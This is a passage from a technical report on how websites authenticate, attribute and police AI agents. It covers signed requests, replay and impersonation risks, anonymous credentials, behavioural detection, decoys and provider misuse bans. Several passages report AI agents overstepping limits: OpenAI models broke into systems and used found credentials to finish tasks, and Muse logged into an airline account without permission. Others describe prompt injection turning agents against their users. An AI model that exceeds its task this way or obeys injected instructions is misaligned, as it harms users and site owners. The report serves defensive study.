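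The site and the operator don't need to have been in contact before. Agreeing on a secret password with each site instead would be impractical for the operator of an agent that visits millions of them.

Many site owners will leave signature checking to their CDN. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes servers that fetch the keys and check the signature before a request reaches the site. The owner's rules then determine whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the request.

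### A signed request, field by field

In the draft's sample request, an agent asks the site origin.example.com for a page. The request has three extra headers, called Signature-Agent, Signature-Input and Signature. Signature-Input contains several fields.

| Field | Sample value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | signer.example.com | Tells the site where to find the keys |
| Covered parts | @authority, signature-agent | Lists what the agent signed: the name of the site it is visiting and the location of its keys |
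| created | 1700000000 | Time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| expires | 1700011111 | Time after which the site should reject the signature |
| keyid | ba3e64== | A hash of the public key (shortened here), which tells the site which key to use |
| tag | web-bot-auth | Separates these signatures from those made for other purposes |
| Signature | abc== | The signature itself (also shortened) |

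The agent's software assembles a short text from the covered parts and the other fields of Signature-Input, then signs it with the private key. The site rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If someone has changed the expiry time or sent a copy of the request to a different site, the two texts differ and the check fails. A shop therefore can't reuse the signature from an agent's visit to pose as that agent at a rival shop.

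### Replay

The sample signature doesn't cover the page's address or the type of request, so anyone who obtains a copy, perhaps from a carelessly stored log, can attach it to any other request to the same site. This is called a replay attack, and it works until the signature expires, just over three hours after signing.

An agent can make a copied signature less useful by signing more of the request, such as the page address and the method (whether it is fetching a page or submitting a form). It can also sign a hash of the request's body, so that changing the contents of an order would invalidate the signature. Meunier and Major leave the hash optional because most bots only fetch pages, and those requests have no body.

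Shorter expiry times also limit the reuse of copied signatures. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), the draft recommends at most 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for repeated signatures. At ten requests a second, someone with a copied signature could send 864,000 requests in 24 hours but only 600 in a minute. If the expiry time is too short, the site may reject honest agents whose clocks are slightly wrong.

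A site can block replays completely by requiring each signature to include a nonce, a value that the site accepts only once. The site then has to remember every nonce until its signature expires, and share the record among all its servers so that a nonce used at one can't be reused at another. At 1,000 signed requests a second, the site has to remember 60,000 nonces if signatures last a minute, and 86.4 million if they last a day.

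### Changing keys and failed lookups

Operators should replace their keys regularly in case someone steals one. Under Web Bot Auth, a site recognises an agent by the address of its key file, not by the key, so the agent keeps its reputation when the key changes. The operator adds the new key to the file, leaves the old one until it expires, and then removes it. The draft's sample file contains a key valid for 30 days, and sites may store a copy of the file for one day.

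The stored copies become a problem if someone steals a key. The operator can remove the key from the file immediately, but has no way to notify the sites. With the sample settings, sites that had just stored the file could keep accepting the thief's signed requests for up to a day.

A site's response to a failed lookup should depend on the cause. If the file loads but no longer contains the key, the operator has probably withdrawn it, and the site should stop accepting it. If the file doesn't load at all, the site has no new information about the key and should keep using its stored copy. Otherwise, a short outage at one operator would make its agents unrecognisable across the web. A site with no stored copy should treat the request as unverified rather than invalid. Meunier and Major advise sites to use this result as one signal among several.

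A careless key lookup also lets an attacker impersonate another operator. Suppose an attacker publishes a key on their own domain and sends the site one validly signed request, so that the site stores the key. The attacker then signs another request with that key but names a famous operator's domain in the Signature-Agent header. A site that searches its stored keys by keyid alone will find the attacker's key, accept the signature and attribute the request to the famous operator. The site must therefore store each key together with the address it came from.

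Because strangers choose the address of the key file, they could also use the lookup for server-side request forgery, which tricks a server into fetching internal pages. The draft recommends that sites refuse internal addresses and limit the file's size and the time spent fetching it.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at the named address signed the covered parts of the request. According to the draft, the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

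A valid signature from best-shopping-agent.example shows a shop that the sender has that domain's key, but not who the sender is. An attacker can register a domain that resembles a famous company's and validly sign requests from it. Sites therefore need a trustworthy list of which domains belong to which companies. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a standard "card" on which an operator states its identity, its agent's purpose and the request rate to expect. A site could compare the stated rate with the real one, but because the operator writes the card itself, the card alone doesn't prove the operator's identity.

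A signature also doesn't make an agent's behaviour safe. The agent that a hostile review tricked into posting its user's address would sign those requests as usual. Reyzelman (2026) similarly argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that identity shows who is visiting a site, but not whether the site should let them in.

A signature can still save a lot of time after something goes wrong. If the scrapers behind the Wikidata outage had signed their requests, the engineers could have grouped the slow queries by signer and known whom to contact, but the scrapers' operators had little reason to sign.

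An attacker can send unsigned requests. A site can't treat a missing signature as a sign of bad intent, because people's browsers and many honest bots don't sign either. An operator whose agent has earned a bad reputation can also buy a new domain and start again. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, since their protocol is meant for honest operators that want sites to recognise them. A site can make the new domain useless by giving unknown signers no more access than unsigned visitors, but honest newcomers then have to build a reputation from nothing.

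### Who signs so far

Companies began using the protocol long before the IETF working group adopted it. Most of the dates below come from Rijo.

| Date | Organisation | Step |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Cloudflare | Published the proposal |
| July 2025 | Cloudflare | Began accepting signatures from bots that want verified status |
| October 2025 | Visa and Mastercard | Built payment protocols for agents on the same method, with Cloudflare |
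| May 2026 | Google | Published instructions for checking its signatures |
| September 2026 | IETF working group | Adopted the draft |
| October 2026 | Meta | Began signing some requests from Muse and a crawler |

Like ChatGPT Agent, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore signs its browser traffic. Other companies run their agents on this service, but the key belongs to the service. A site can therefore tell that a request came through Amazon, but not which customer sent it. Amazon plans to introduce separate keys for customers.

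Google signs only some requests from Google-Agent, which visits pages on users' behalf. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that the signed requests carry the identity agent.bot.goog. Google advises sites to keep relying on IP addresses and reverse DNS, in which a site looks up the name registered for an address. Search Engine Journal's *Google Is Testing New Bot Authorization Standard* warns that blocking unsigned requests could turn away genuine Google traffic.

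Around October 12, Meta began signing some requests from Muse and the crawler Meta-WebIndexer without announcing it. Jérôme Segura, head of threat research at DataDome, noticed the signatures. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that Segura saw only a "relatively small number" of signed requests and still considered fingerprinting necessary. The change is notable for Muse, though, because Amazon had blocked it in September partly for not identifying itself.

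Partial signing does little against impostors. As long as Google leaves some requests unsigned, a site can't reject an unsigned request that claims to come from Google-Agent, so an impostor can just leave out the signature. The site then has to rely on address checks like those that caught the impostors in September. Once a bot's operator signs every request and announces this, sites can safely refuse unsigned requests under that bot's name. Until then, signatures mainly help honest agents get in, for instance when an agent's address has a bad reputation.

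### The open-web objection

*The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026), written for EFF, warns that signatures that reliably identify bots would let sites block anyone they like, including competitors, dissidents and people who haven't paid. Journalists, researchers and archives use automated tools to read public pages. If sites admitted only bots on an approved list, they could charge for a place on it, and people who couldn't pay would lose access. Noble accepts that overly aggressive bots can take sites offline and considers protection against them a good aim.

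Opponents have also made this argument to the working group. In slides from an IETF meeting, they gave examples of organisations with a motive to block one another, such as Walmart and Amazon, or governments and the watchdogs that monitor them. They also warned that privileged bots would get a "superhighway" while unwelcome ones would face higher costs or even false data.

Supporters reply that anonymity already puts agents at a disadvantage. IETF's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a slide deck by a Google employee, calls agents "guilty by association" because anti-abuse systems look for any automation. Signatures would let sites that want agents' business admit them, and could help small operators that can't afford their own IP addresses. The draft also leaves signing voluntary and gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently.

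This last point doesn't answer EFF's concern about what sites will do with signatures, whatever the draft recommends. Cloudflare's position suggests that anonymous visitors may face more obstacles. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* quotes the company as saying that unidentified visitors "are not inherently untrustworthy, but they need to prove themselves more." Cloudflare also requires operators to register their keys before it treats their bots as verified, although the protocol doesn't require registration. Because so many sites use Cloudflare, its rules could matter more in practice than the IETF's.

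Signatures may also strengthen sites' legal position. In January, Srinivasan (2026) argued in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* that US computer-fraud law favours sites that put up a real technical barrier over those that only publish rules. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Comet, which depended on who accesses a site, followed in August.

Sites can already block unwelcome researchers by IP address or with CAPTCHAs. Signatures would make it easier to block all bots except an approved few, because a site could still admit the search engines it depends on. Whether EFF's fear comes true depends on how many sites choose to do this.

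### Proving good standing without a name

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a compromise in which a site learns that someone has vetted a bot, but not which bot it is. Suppose Alice runs a small research crawler:

1. Alice registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks bots against a published policy. The anchor gives her a signed endorsement.
2. At each new site, her crawler uses a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows it has a valid endorsement without revealing whose.
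3. The site gives the crawler a credential that is good for a limited number of requests.
4. The proof also contains a code that stays the same for that endorsement, site and time period. If Alice asks for a second credential too soon, the site sees the same code and refuses.

The site can limit how much each bot requests, but if it disapproves of Alice's research, it can't single her out. For the same reason, it can't blocklist a badly behaved bot or review what one bot did over several visits. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that credential stuffing would become harder to detect. An operator could also raise its request limit by collecting several endorsements. If each cost $100 and allowed 1,000 requests a day at a site, 50 of them would allow 50,000 requests a day for $5,000. The design is an early draft that has had little security analysis.

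A related project, PACT, has more powerful backers. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced that it was working with the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox on anonymous tokens for people and authorised agents. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reports that sites should not be able to use the tokens to track anyone. But anonymity alone wouldn't keep access open. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* quotes a warning that once sites can check anonymous proofs, "what gets proven can expand". A site might first ask for proof of good behaviour and later demand an account with a particular company.

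### Proof of the user's delegation

Web Bot Auth identifies the agent's side of a visit but not the user. Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to one person, because sites could use them to track that person. They leave delegation (proof that one party has authorised another to act for it) to a later document. In one of their examples, Alice's agent uses a remote browser run by someone else. The agent signs the request, and the browser adds a second signature that covers the first. The site can then confirm that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but it can't tell whether the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

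Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (November 5, 2026) introduces Trusted Agent Delegation, a project to fill this gap. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells Cloudflare's example of Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove which of them authorised it, because it dealt only with Ezra.

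The project defines four levels of identification, and a site would choose among them according to the risk. The last column gives examples of how a shop might use each.

| Level | What the site can recognise | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the agent | Reading a product page |
| Session | One run of the agent | Filling a basket |
| Account | The same user on later visits | Ordering to the usual address |
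| Unique | The same person everywhere | Buying scarce concert tickets |

At the account level, the agent's operator or another company supplies a lasting identifier for the user. At the unique level, the user needs something like a government ID or World ID, a proof-of-personhood credential. Tools for Humanity, Cloudflare's partner in the project, provides World ID and would benefit if sites began to demand such proof. An identifier that stays the same on every site would also let sites combine their records of one person's visits, the kind of tracking that anonymous credentials are designed to prevent.

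Even the unique level shows only who sent the agent, not what they asked it to do. A customer who asked for a red kettle and received three blue ones could truthfully say that they never approved the order. To settle the dispute, the shop would need a record of the instruction or a confirmation from the customer's own device. An OAuth token can at least show which permissions the user gave the agent, but the user has to approve a separate token for each site, and many sites don't offer them.

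Trusted Agent Delegation is still a plan. Cloudflare wants a coalition to take well-defined problems to the IETF, but has given no timetable. Rijo (2026) notes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that Cloudflare has not named the coalition's members. The plan covers agents that run in someone else's data centre, and Cloudflare treats agents on the user's own computer separately.

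### Payment credentials

A seller may care more about whether an agent will pay than about who it is. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on the signatures that Web Bot Auth uses. Rijo reports that an agent has since made its first card payment in the Netherlands.

Cloudflare announced another method on August 4, 2026, though almost none of it worked at the time, according to Search Engine Journal. A person or company would keep stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold the value of an ordinary currency) in an account wallet. The owner would give each agent a separate wallet with a spending allowance, a list of permitted sellers and a maximum payment. An agent could also carry a readable name, such as research.example.cloudflare.pay, so the seller can see whose account it uses. The name would be optional, but a seller could refuse agents without one.

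Spending limits would protect users even when an agent misbehaves. If an agent can spend $100 a week and at most $20 at a time, a hostile web page that takes control of it can take no more than $100 that week, and taking the full amount would require at least five payments. If the agent can pay only three named sellers, the attacker would also need a way to profit from payments to one of them.

For cheap digital goods, such as a single article, payment could largely replace identification, because the seller receives the money before releasing the article and has little reason to ask who paid. For physical goods, such as a kettle, the seller needs a delivery address and the buyer may want to return the item. Stablecoin payments also generally lack chargebacks, which let card customers recover money through their bank. Their absence protects the shop from customers who falsely deny an order,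 but the user bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing.

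## Identifying malicious users and the operators behind agents

A signature can show a shop which company's agent it is dealing with, and a payment credential can show that the agent can pay. The shop may still not know who sent the agent or whether that person means harm. Suppose its staff discover that an automated visitor accessed 40 customers' accounts overnight. They can block the session at once, but before they close a customer's account, complain to an AI company or go to the police, they need answers to four questions.

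| Question | Evidence the shop may have | Why the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which product or model was it? | Browser traits, typing, order of actions | Thousands of people use the same product |
| Which operator ran it? | Signature, network addresses, timing of updates | Anyone can run an open-source agent |
| Which user sent it? | Account, payment card, login token | The account may be stolen |
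| Did anyone mean harm? | Everything the session did | The agent may have a bug or have overstepped its task |

Knowing which agent visited a site often doesn't reveal who ran it or whether they meant harm. Browser Use is open source, so an online shop that recognises it still doesn't know who ran it. A harmful act also doesn't prove that anyone intended harm. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into live systems and copied non-public records when their task was only to look up public data.

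### Recognising the product or the model

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, tried to identify which agent product was visiting a website. They built a seven-page site with small traps, such as a button that appears only when the pointer is over a panel. Six agents each went through the site 30 times with the same prompt, 30 people did the same tasks, and three conventional crawlers made 30 visits each.

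With complete sessions, the classifier identified the six agents and the people without error, even when it used only behaviour. Network traits were much less reliable, with F1 scores of 0.74 for the encrypted handshake and 0.79 for the headers. Gemini's score was zero on both because its connections looked almost the same as those of Claude and ChatGPT. After three requests, the F1 score with all the features was only a little above 0.6.

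The classifier's perfect score probably depends on the test site. Four of the agents skipped the last task in every run, and only two clicked the button that appeared under the pointer. The classifier's features included which pages a visitor had opened, so it could have learned habits that would never occur on a real shop's site. Kang and colleagues did not test later versions of the agents. They argue that imitating a person on every layer would take a lot of resources, but they left testing this for later.

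*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's recorded actions can identify the language model choosing them. The researchers connected 14 models to the same harness, the software that turns a model's decisions into clicks and keystrokes. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon while a script recorded what it did and when. The best F1 score was 96%, for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of Wikipedia questions, and the worst was 45%, for a small GLM model on shopping tasks. Guessing would give about 7%. Averaged over all the tasks, F1 was 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after 50 and 75% for complete sessions.

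The length and variability of the pauses between actions were the most useful clues, so adding random delays lowered the classifier's accuracy. Its accuracy largely recovered after the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions. Changing the harness had a larger effect. When the researchers trained the classifier on one harness and tested it on another, accuracy fell almost to chance, but training on both raised F1 to between 0.74 and 0.81. An attacker who writes a new harness would probably escape identification until someone collected labelled sessions from it.

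The classifier was also poor at detecting models that were not in its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored above 0.6 for most models. For Seed-2.0-Lite, it scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, although this was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had trained on it.

A shop might use this kind of attribution to decide which AI company to contact. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a hostile site could also recognise a visiting model this way and show it a prompt injection known to work on that model. An auditor who checked the site with a different model would see nothing wrong.

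### Finding the operator

A company that runs many browsers in its own cloud can reveal itself when it updates them. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* describes a case from Cequence, a bot detection vendor. In September 2026, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, new automated traffic appeared on a telecom carrier's sites. Within three weeks it had grown from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. It presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser, signed in, passed a second identity check, read bills and put phones in baskets.

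When a new browser version came out, the carrier's human customers took about two weeks to adopt it, because their computers updated at different times. The share of unlabelled traffic using the new version rose from almost nothing to about 98% in 48 hours, which suggests that one operator had updated all the browsers together.

Cequence did not name the operator. The description would fit Meta's cloud-based Muse, which launched on September 8, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). But a matching launch date is weak evidence, and update timing alone can show only that the same party manages the browsers. An employer that updates all its staff laptops in one night would produce a similar jump. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring.

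In that case the carrier probably knew the users, since they had signed in, but not the operator. *Population Two Arrives*, by Kevin Gosschalk of the bot-protection company Arkose Labs, shows how easily this happens. Gosschalk asked Muse to book a flight on his United Airlines account. Muse replied that there was no direct connection to the airline, then opened a browser, signed in with his credentials and booked the flight. United had not built anything for agents or agreed to admit them.

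False names like those in Fastly's September count also make it harder to identify operators. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports that Cequence blocked 37,917 visits between May 16 and November 15 from bots that used AI agents' names while looking for keys, configuration files and administration pages. Searches of this kind made up 63% of all visits under the names of Perplexity's agents. Cequence cautions that the figure doesn't implicate Perplexity.

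### Linking accounts to one person

When a visitor signs in to an online shop, the shop has an account name, but the account may be stolen or one of hundreds that a single person controls. Staff can look for traits that accounts share, such as a payment card, a delivery address or a login token. The rarer a shared trait is, the stronger the evidence that the accounts are linked. Suppose two accounts have the same screen size, which 1% of customers have, and the same set of fonts, which 0.1% have. If these traits are unrelated, a random customer has both with probability 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The match still isn't conclusive, because in a shop with a million customers, about ten would have both traits by coincidence.

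Reused tokens are stronger evidence because a site gives each one to a single session. *The massive stealthy bot attacks hitting telecom APIs*, by Mills of Cequence, describes an earlier attack on a telecom operator. The attackers sent 22 million requests to six APIs, partly to find valid phone serial numbers for fraudulent trade-ins. They used household IP addresses in the operator's own country and worked during business hours, so each request looked normal. The operator connected the requests by tracking reused tokens and noticing that someone was trying serial numbers systematically.

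Families, offices and public libraries also share addresses, devices and sometimes cards. A link between accounts is a good reason for staff to look more closely, but a shop that bans every linked account will ban innocent people who live together.

### Intent over a whole session

An agent that browses quickly and goes through checkout could be a customer's assistant or part of a fraud operation. HUMAN Security's *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026) notes that the behavior is the same in both cases but the intent differs. Any single action may be ambiguous, so sites look for evidence of intent across the whole session.

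One signal of a malicious user is the share of sign-in attempts that fail. Suppose honest sign-ins fail 20% of the time and credential-stuffing attempts fail 99.5% of the time. Each failure then multiplies the odds that the visitor is an attacker by 0.995/0.2, or about 5. If one visitor in 1,000 is an attacker, the odds start at about 1 to 1,000. After five failures in a row they are about 3 to 1, and after seven about 75 to 1. A successful sign-in divides the odds by 160.

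This calculation treats the attempts as independent, so it overstates the evidence against someone who has forgotten a password and keeps trying. The site can correct for this by counting the different usernames tried, since a forgetful customer tries one or two and a credential-stuffing bot uses a new one almost every time. Without this correction, the legitimate VS Code users behind GitHub's surge in failed logins in August would have looked like attackers.

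Cequence reports a much clearer case, in which an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer AI agent during one week in October 2026. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. Cequence identified the traffic as credential stuffing. According to Help Net Security, it was about one and a half times as large as all the genuine agent traffic that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

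The false name made the attack easier to spot, because the marketplace could group all the visits by it, whatever addresses they came from. It is odd that every visit failed, since about 2,000 would have succeeded at the 0.5% rate in the earlier example. Either the attackers had a very poor list, or the marketplace was rejecting the requests before it checked the passwords. If it was rejecting them early, the failures would be evidence of the marketplace's defences more than of the visitors' intent, and the concentration of visits on a single page would be better evidence of intent.

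Another signal is the order in which a visitor opens pages. Cequence's Intent Graph builds a separate model of how real users move through each application, according to Help Net Security's *Cequence introduces behavioral bot detection and biometric verification without CAPTCHAs* (2026). A simple version could count how often customers go from one page to another. Suppose 2% of customers go straight from signing in to changing their email address, and 1% of those go straight on to gift cards. One session in 5,000 would follow that path. A thief might follow it too, to lock out the owner and spend the balance. But at a shop with 100,000 sign-ins a day, about 20 honest customers would do the same each day, so the shop should ask for a second proof of identity rather than close their accounts.

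Short sessions contain too little behaviour for either method. Akamai found that the people its model mistook for agents had usually opened a page, clicked one link and left.

### 3.5 million blocked sign-ins

A third Cequence case is often used to promote behavioural detection. At a global consumer brand, Cequence blocked 3.51 million sign-in attempts in 31 days, 82% of which scored too low to trigger ordinary bot detection. Help Net Security reported this alongside the cases from the autumn, but Cequence had published it in April, in Siefker's *What the Rest of the Industry Isn’t Telling You* (2026).

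The source of the traffic makes the case harder to judge. Harrell (2026) explains in *When AI Agents Become Bots* that the sign-ins came from a free Python library. People had built it into AI assistants and home automation systems to log in to the brand's service and fetch their own data. Most of the blocks, 3.09 million, relied on one signal. The library sent credentials straight to the mobile service's login page without first opening a normal browser session, and it handled cookies differently from people's browsers.

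The library's developers tried to get around the blocks by changing browser names, moving to other machines and finally controlling a real browser. None of this worked, which is fairly good evidence that the signal is hard to fake. They eventually abandoned the library.

Cequence had therefore detected automation that the brand did not permit, but had not shown that the people behind it meant harm. Harrell argues that intent makes no difference to the security problem, since millions of logins cost money and the accounts held health data. That is a reasonable argument for slowing or blocking the library, but a poor one for treating its users as criminals. Siefker writes that the blocking disrupted no legitimate customers, but also that "real end users" were behind the requests. Those users presumably lost a tool they had chosen.

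The 82% is a share of blocked traffic, so it measures how much the older scores missed, not how often the newer method is wrong. Neither Harrell nor Siefker gives a false positive rate. Both work in sales or marketing at Cequence.

In a sample of 281,627 agent visits from mid-October, Cequence found that 85% only read pages or compared products. It advises sites to save extra checks, like the confirmations described earlier, for payments and for changes to a payee or to who controls an account. The number of such checks will grow, because agents are doing more than reading. Infosecurity Magazine reports that among the established agents Cequence tracked, the share of visits that involved signing in, booking, buying or managing an account rose from 1.4% in May to 13% in November. For Muse, the share was 51% in its first 30 days.

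### Decoys

A site can also plant decoys, called honeypots or honeytokens, that no legitimate visitor has a reason to use. The shop described earlier, whose telephone-support contractor could open 200,000 customer records, might add 20 invented customers at random places in the list. These customers will never call, so a support worker has no reason to open their records.

An agent that copies the whole list will open the decoy records. If N records include k decoys at random positions, the agent reaches the first decoy after an average of (N + 1)/(k + 1) records. With 200,020 records and 20 decoys, that is about 9,500 records. At one record every five seconds, the first decoy would trigger the alarm after about 13 hours, while a full copy would take 12 days. With 200 decoys, the alarm would take less than an hour and a half. An agent that copied only 360 records would have a 96% chance of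 missing all 20 decoys.

Fake credentials can catch impostors who search sites for ".env" files. A site can publish such a file containing an invented API key that gives no access but triggers an alert when someone tries it. Unlike a mistyped password, a long random key isn't entered by accident, so whoever used it must have read the file or received the key from someone who had.

Even triggering a decoy doesn't prove malicious intent. The manager at the support contractor, who only wanted to know which customers might leave, would trigger the alarm just as a thief would. While trying to finish their tasks, OpenAI's agents used credentials they found in public places, and they would probably have tried a fake key too. Hidden links are worse decoys. Kang and colleagues note that some agents read a page's underlying structure, which can include content that people don't see, so an honest shopping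 agent might follow a link its user never saw. Some screen readers could lead a blind customer to the same link.

There is little evidence on how well decoys work against agents. CISO Platform's *cside Research Reveals AI Agent Attackers Use Stealth Browsers* describes a survey by the security company cside in which security staff named decoys and behavioural analysis as the defences that worked. The survey covered only 48 people, of whom about 18 (37%) had adopted defences designed for agents.

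### What only the AI provider can see

The shop in the opening example knows that someone opened 40 accounts. If the agent used a model from a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, the provider may have the prompt that started the agent. The prompt might show that the user supplied a list of stolen passwords, or that the user asked for something harmless and the agent went beyond the request. The provider can also see what else the user's account with it has been used for, how the account's owner pays, and often which tools the model has called.

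Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026). Its researchers matched 13,873 actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The espionage campaign in which attackers directed Claude Code received the maximum risk score, although it used about as many techniques as some medium-risk cases. It stood out because the attackers had an agent coordinate the work. Anthropic expects the code and tools that people build around a model to become a better sign of danger than individual prompts. It chose these accounts because it had detailed records on them, so they don't represent misuse in general.

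### How providers find and ban accounts

Misuse investigations at AI companies tend to follow a common pattern:

1. Investigators start with a lead, such as a prompt that an automatic filter flagged, a tip from another company or suspicious material published online.
2. They read the account's history to see what its owner was trying to do.
3. They look for other accounts with the same payment details, network addresses, working hours or prompts.
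4. They ban the whole group, add what they learned to the filters and, in some cases, inform the authorities or other companies.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators started from a small lead, some AI-generated social media posts, and ended up banning a group of accounts. The accounts promoted a supposed research institute with copied academic work and a ranking that favoured Russia. In later cases, OpenAI could also read the operators' internal progress reports, which appeared to exaggerate their success, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. Investigators can trace a hacking group's accounts in the same way, although these cases involved propaganda rather than attacks on websites.

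Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 10, 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One shows why linking accounts matters, because its scale became clear only when the accounts were added together. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to operators connected with Alibaba, who allegedly used Claude's answers to improve Alibaba's own models. The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 per account, which a busy company's agent could plausibly need.

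The account holder may not be the person who wrote the prompt. Anthropic traced one blocked request, about making a virus more dangerous, to a reseller that served dozens of researchers in a country where Claude is unavailable. According to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell*, the reseller routed its traffic through the United States, used a type of access that left Anthropic with no record of the content, and sent any prompt that Claude refused to a more permissive competitor. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the reseller returned under new identities within days.

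Investigators may be unable to judge intent even when they can read the prompts. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the biology cases "an incredibly nuanced situation", according to The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*. Attackers also lie to the model, as the espionage group did.

Bans cost providers money. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the company warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Providers also choose which cases to publish, so outsiders can't tell how many malicious accounts they miss.

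A site that wants a provider's help should send exact times, network addresses and any signatures, so that the provider can search its own records. The site must first know which provider to ask, and Wikimedia's engineers didn't know this during the Wikidata outage. The search can also take days. After Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, OpenAI needed four days to connect the attack to its own agents.

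### Verified access for security researchers

A researcher who tests a shop's login page with its owner's permission may send a model the same prompts as a thief would. A provider that blocks both weakens defenders, as Hugging Face found after the July attack. Providers have therefore started to give some users more freedom than others. OpenAI began releasing some of its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to a stronger model.

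In such a scheme, a provider might check an applicant's identity and employer, ask which systems they are responsible for, and then relax the filters for that account while still logging its use. The provider no longer has to guess from each prompt whether the user is honest, and it knows whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

The checks work best for people at established companies, because a student or an independent researcher may find just as many flaws but has no employer to vouch for them. A verified account is also worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so the provider should protect it with strong login checks and watch for sudden changes in how it is used. Permission should cover only specific systems. A researcher hired by one shop has no right to test its competitors, and the provider can enforce that limit only if it knows which systems the researcher may attack.

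### Models that no provider watches

AI companies can't see an attacker's prompts or ban the attacker if the attacker runs the model privately. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files that make up the model, so anyone with suitable computers can do this. If the attacker rents the computers, the hosting company has payment details but normally doesn't monitor what the model is doing.

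Help Net Security reports OpenAI's estimate that some open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading ones in cyber capabilities. Attackers can also divide work among several models. One operation that OpenAI disrupted used ChatGPT alongside the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which ran on local machines, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user later asked it to polish status reports about the same campaign. OpenAI learned about the operation because its members kept using ChatGPT for routine writing, which a more careful group would have avoided.

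Most people who run models privately have ordinary reasons, such as keeping medical or business data away from outside companies. A shop that somehow recognised an open-weight model would therefore have little reason to suspect its user. The shop would have to rely on what it can observe itself, such as failed sign-ins, links between accounts and interactions with decoys.

### Identity checks and shared lists of suspects

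Because behaviour is ambiguous and providers see only part of the traffic, some security specialists want agents and their users to prove more about themselves. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, recommends "Know Your Agent" checks, named after banks' identity checks on customers. These would cover whether an agent is authorised, whether it is an impostor and how it behaves.

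Cequence offers a narrower check, in which a person uses a fingerprint or face scan on their own device to confirm a sensitive action, such as a bank transfer, before it goes ahead. The scan never leaves the device, according to Compare the Cloud's *Cequence Launches Behavioural Bot Detection and Biometric Verification Built for Agentic AI*. This is much safer for the customer than sending an identity document to every shop, because the shops have no document to lose. The check still excludes people without a suitable device, and it proves only that a person was present, so a criminal can approve a fraudulent transfer with their own face or pay someone else to do it.

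Sites and providers can also warn one another about suspects. A marketplace that has identified a credential-stuffing attack could send other shops the attackers' addresses and browser traits within minutes. But false reports would spread just as quickly. Suppose 20 shops each wrongly flag 0.1% of people, their errors are unrelated, and each shop blocks everyone on a shared list. The list would wrongly exclude almost 2% of people (1 − 0.999²⁰) from all 20 shops, and most of them would never learn which shop had made the mistake.

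Shops that warn each other about malicious users can reduce the risk to innocent customers by sharing technical traits instead of names, stating how strong the evidence is and letting each entry expire. Expiry matters because a home IP address may belong to a different household a week later. A shop that receives a warning can add a login check, which an innocent customer can pass, before it considers a ban. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries in its biology cases because some of the researchers may not have intended harm. The same caution makes sense for a shop whose evidence is little more than a suspicious session.

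## Monitoring what agents do while they run

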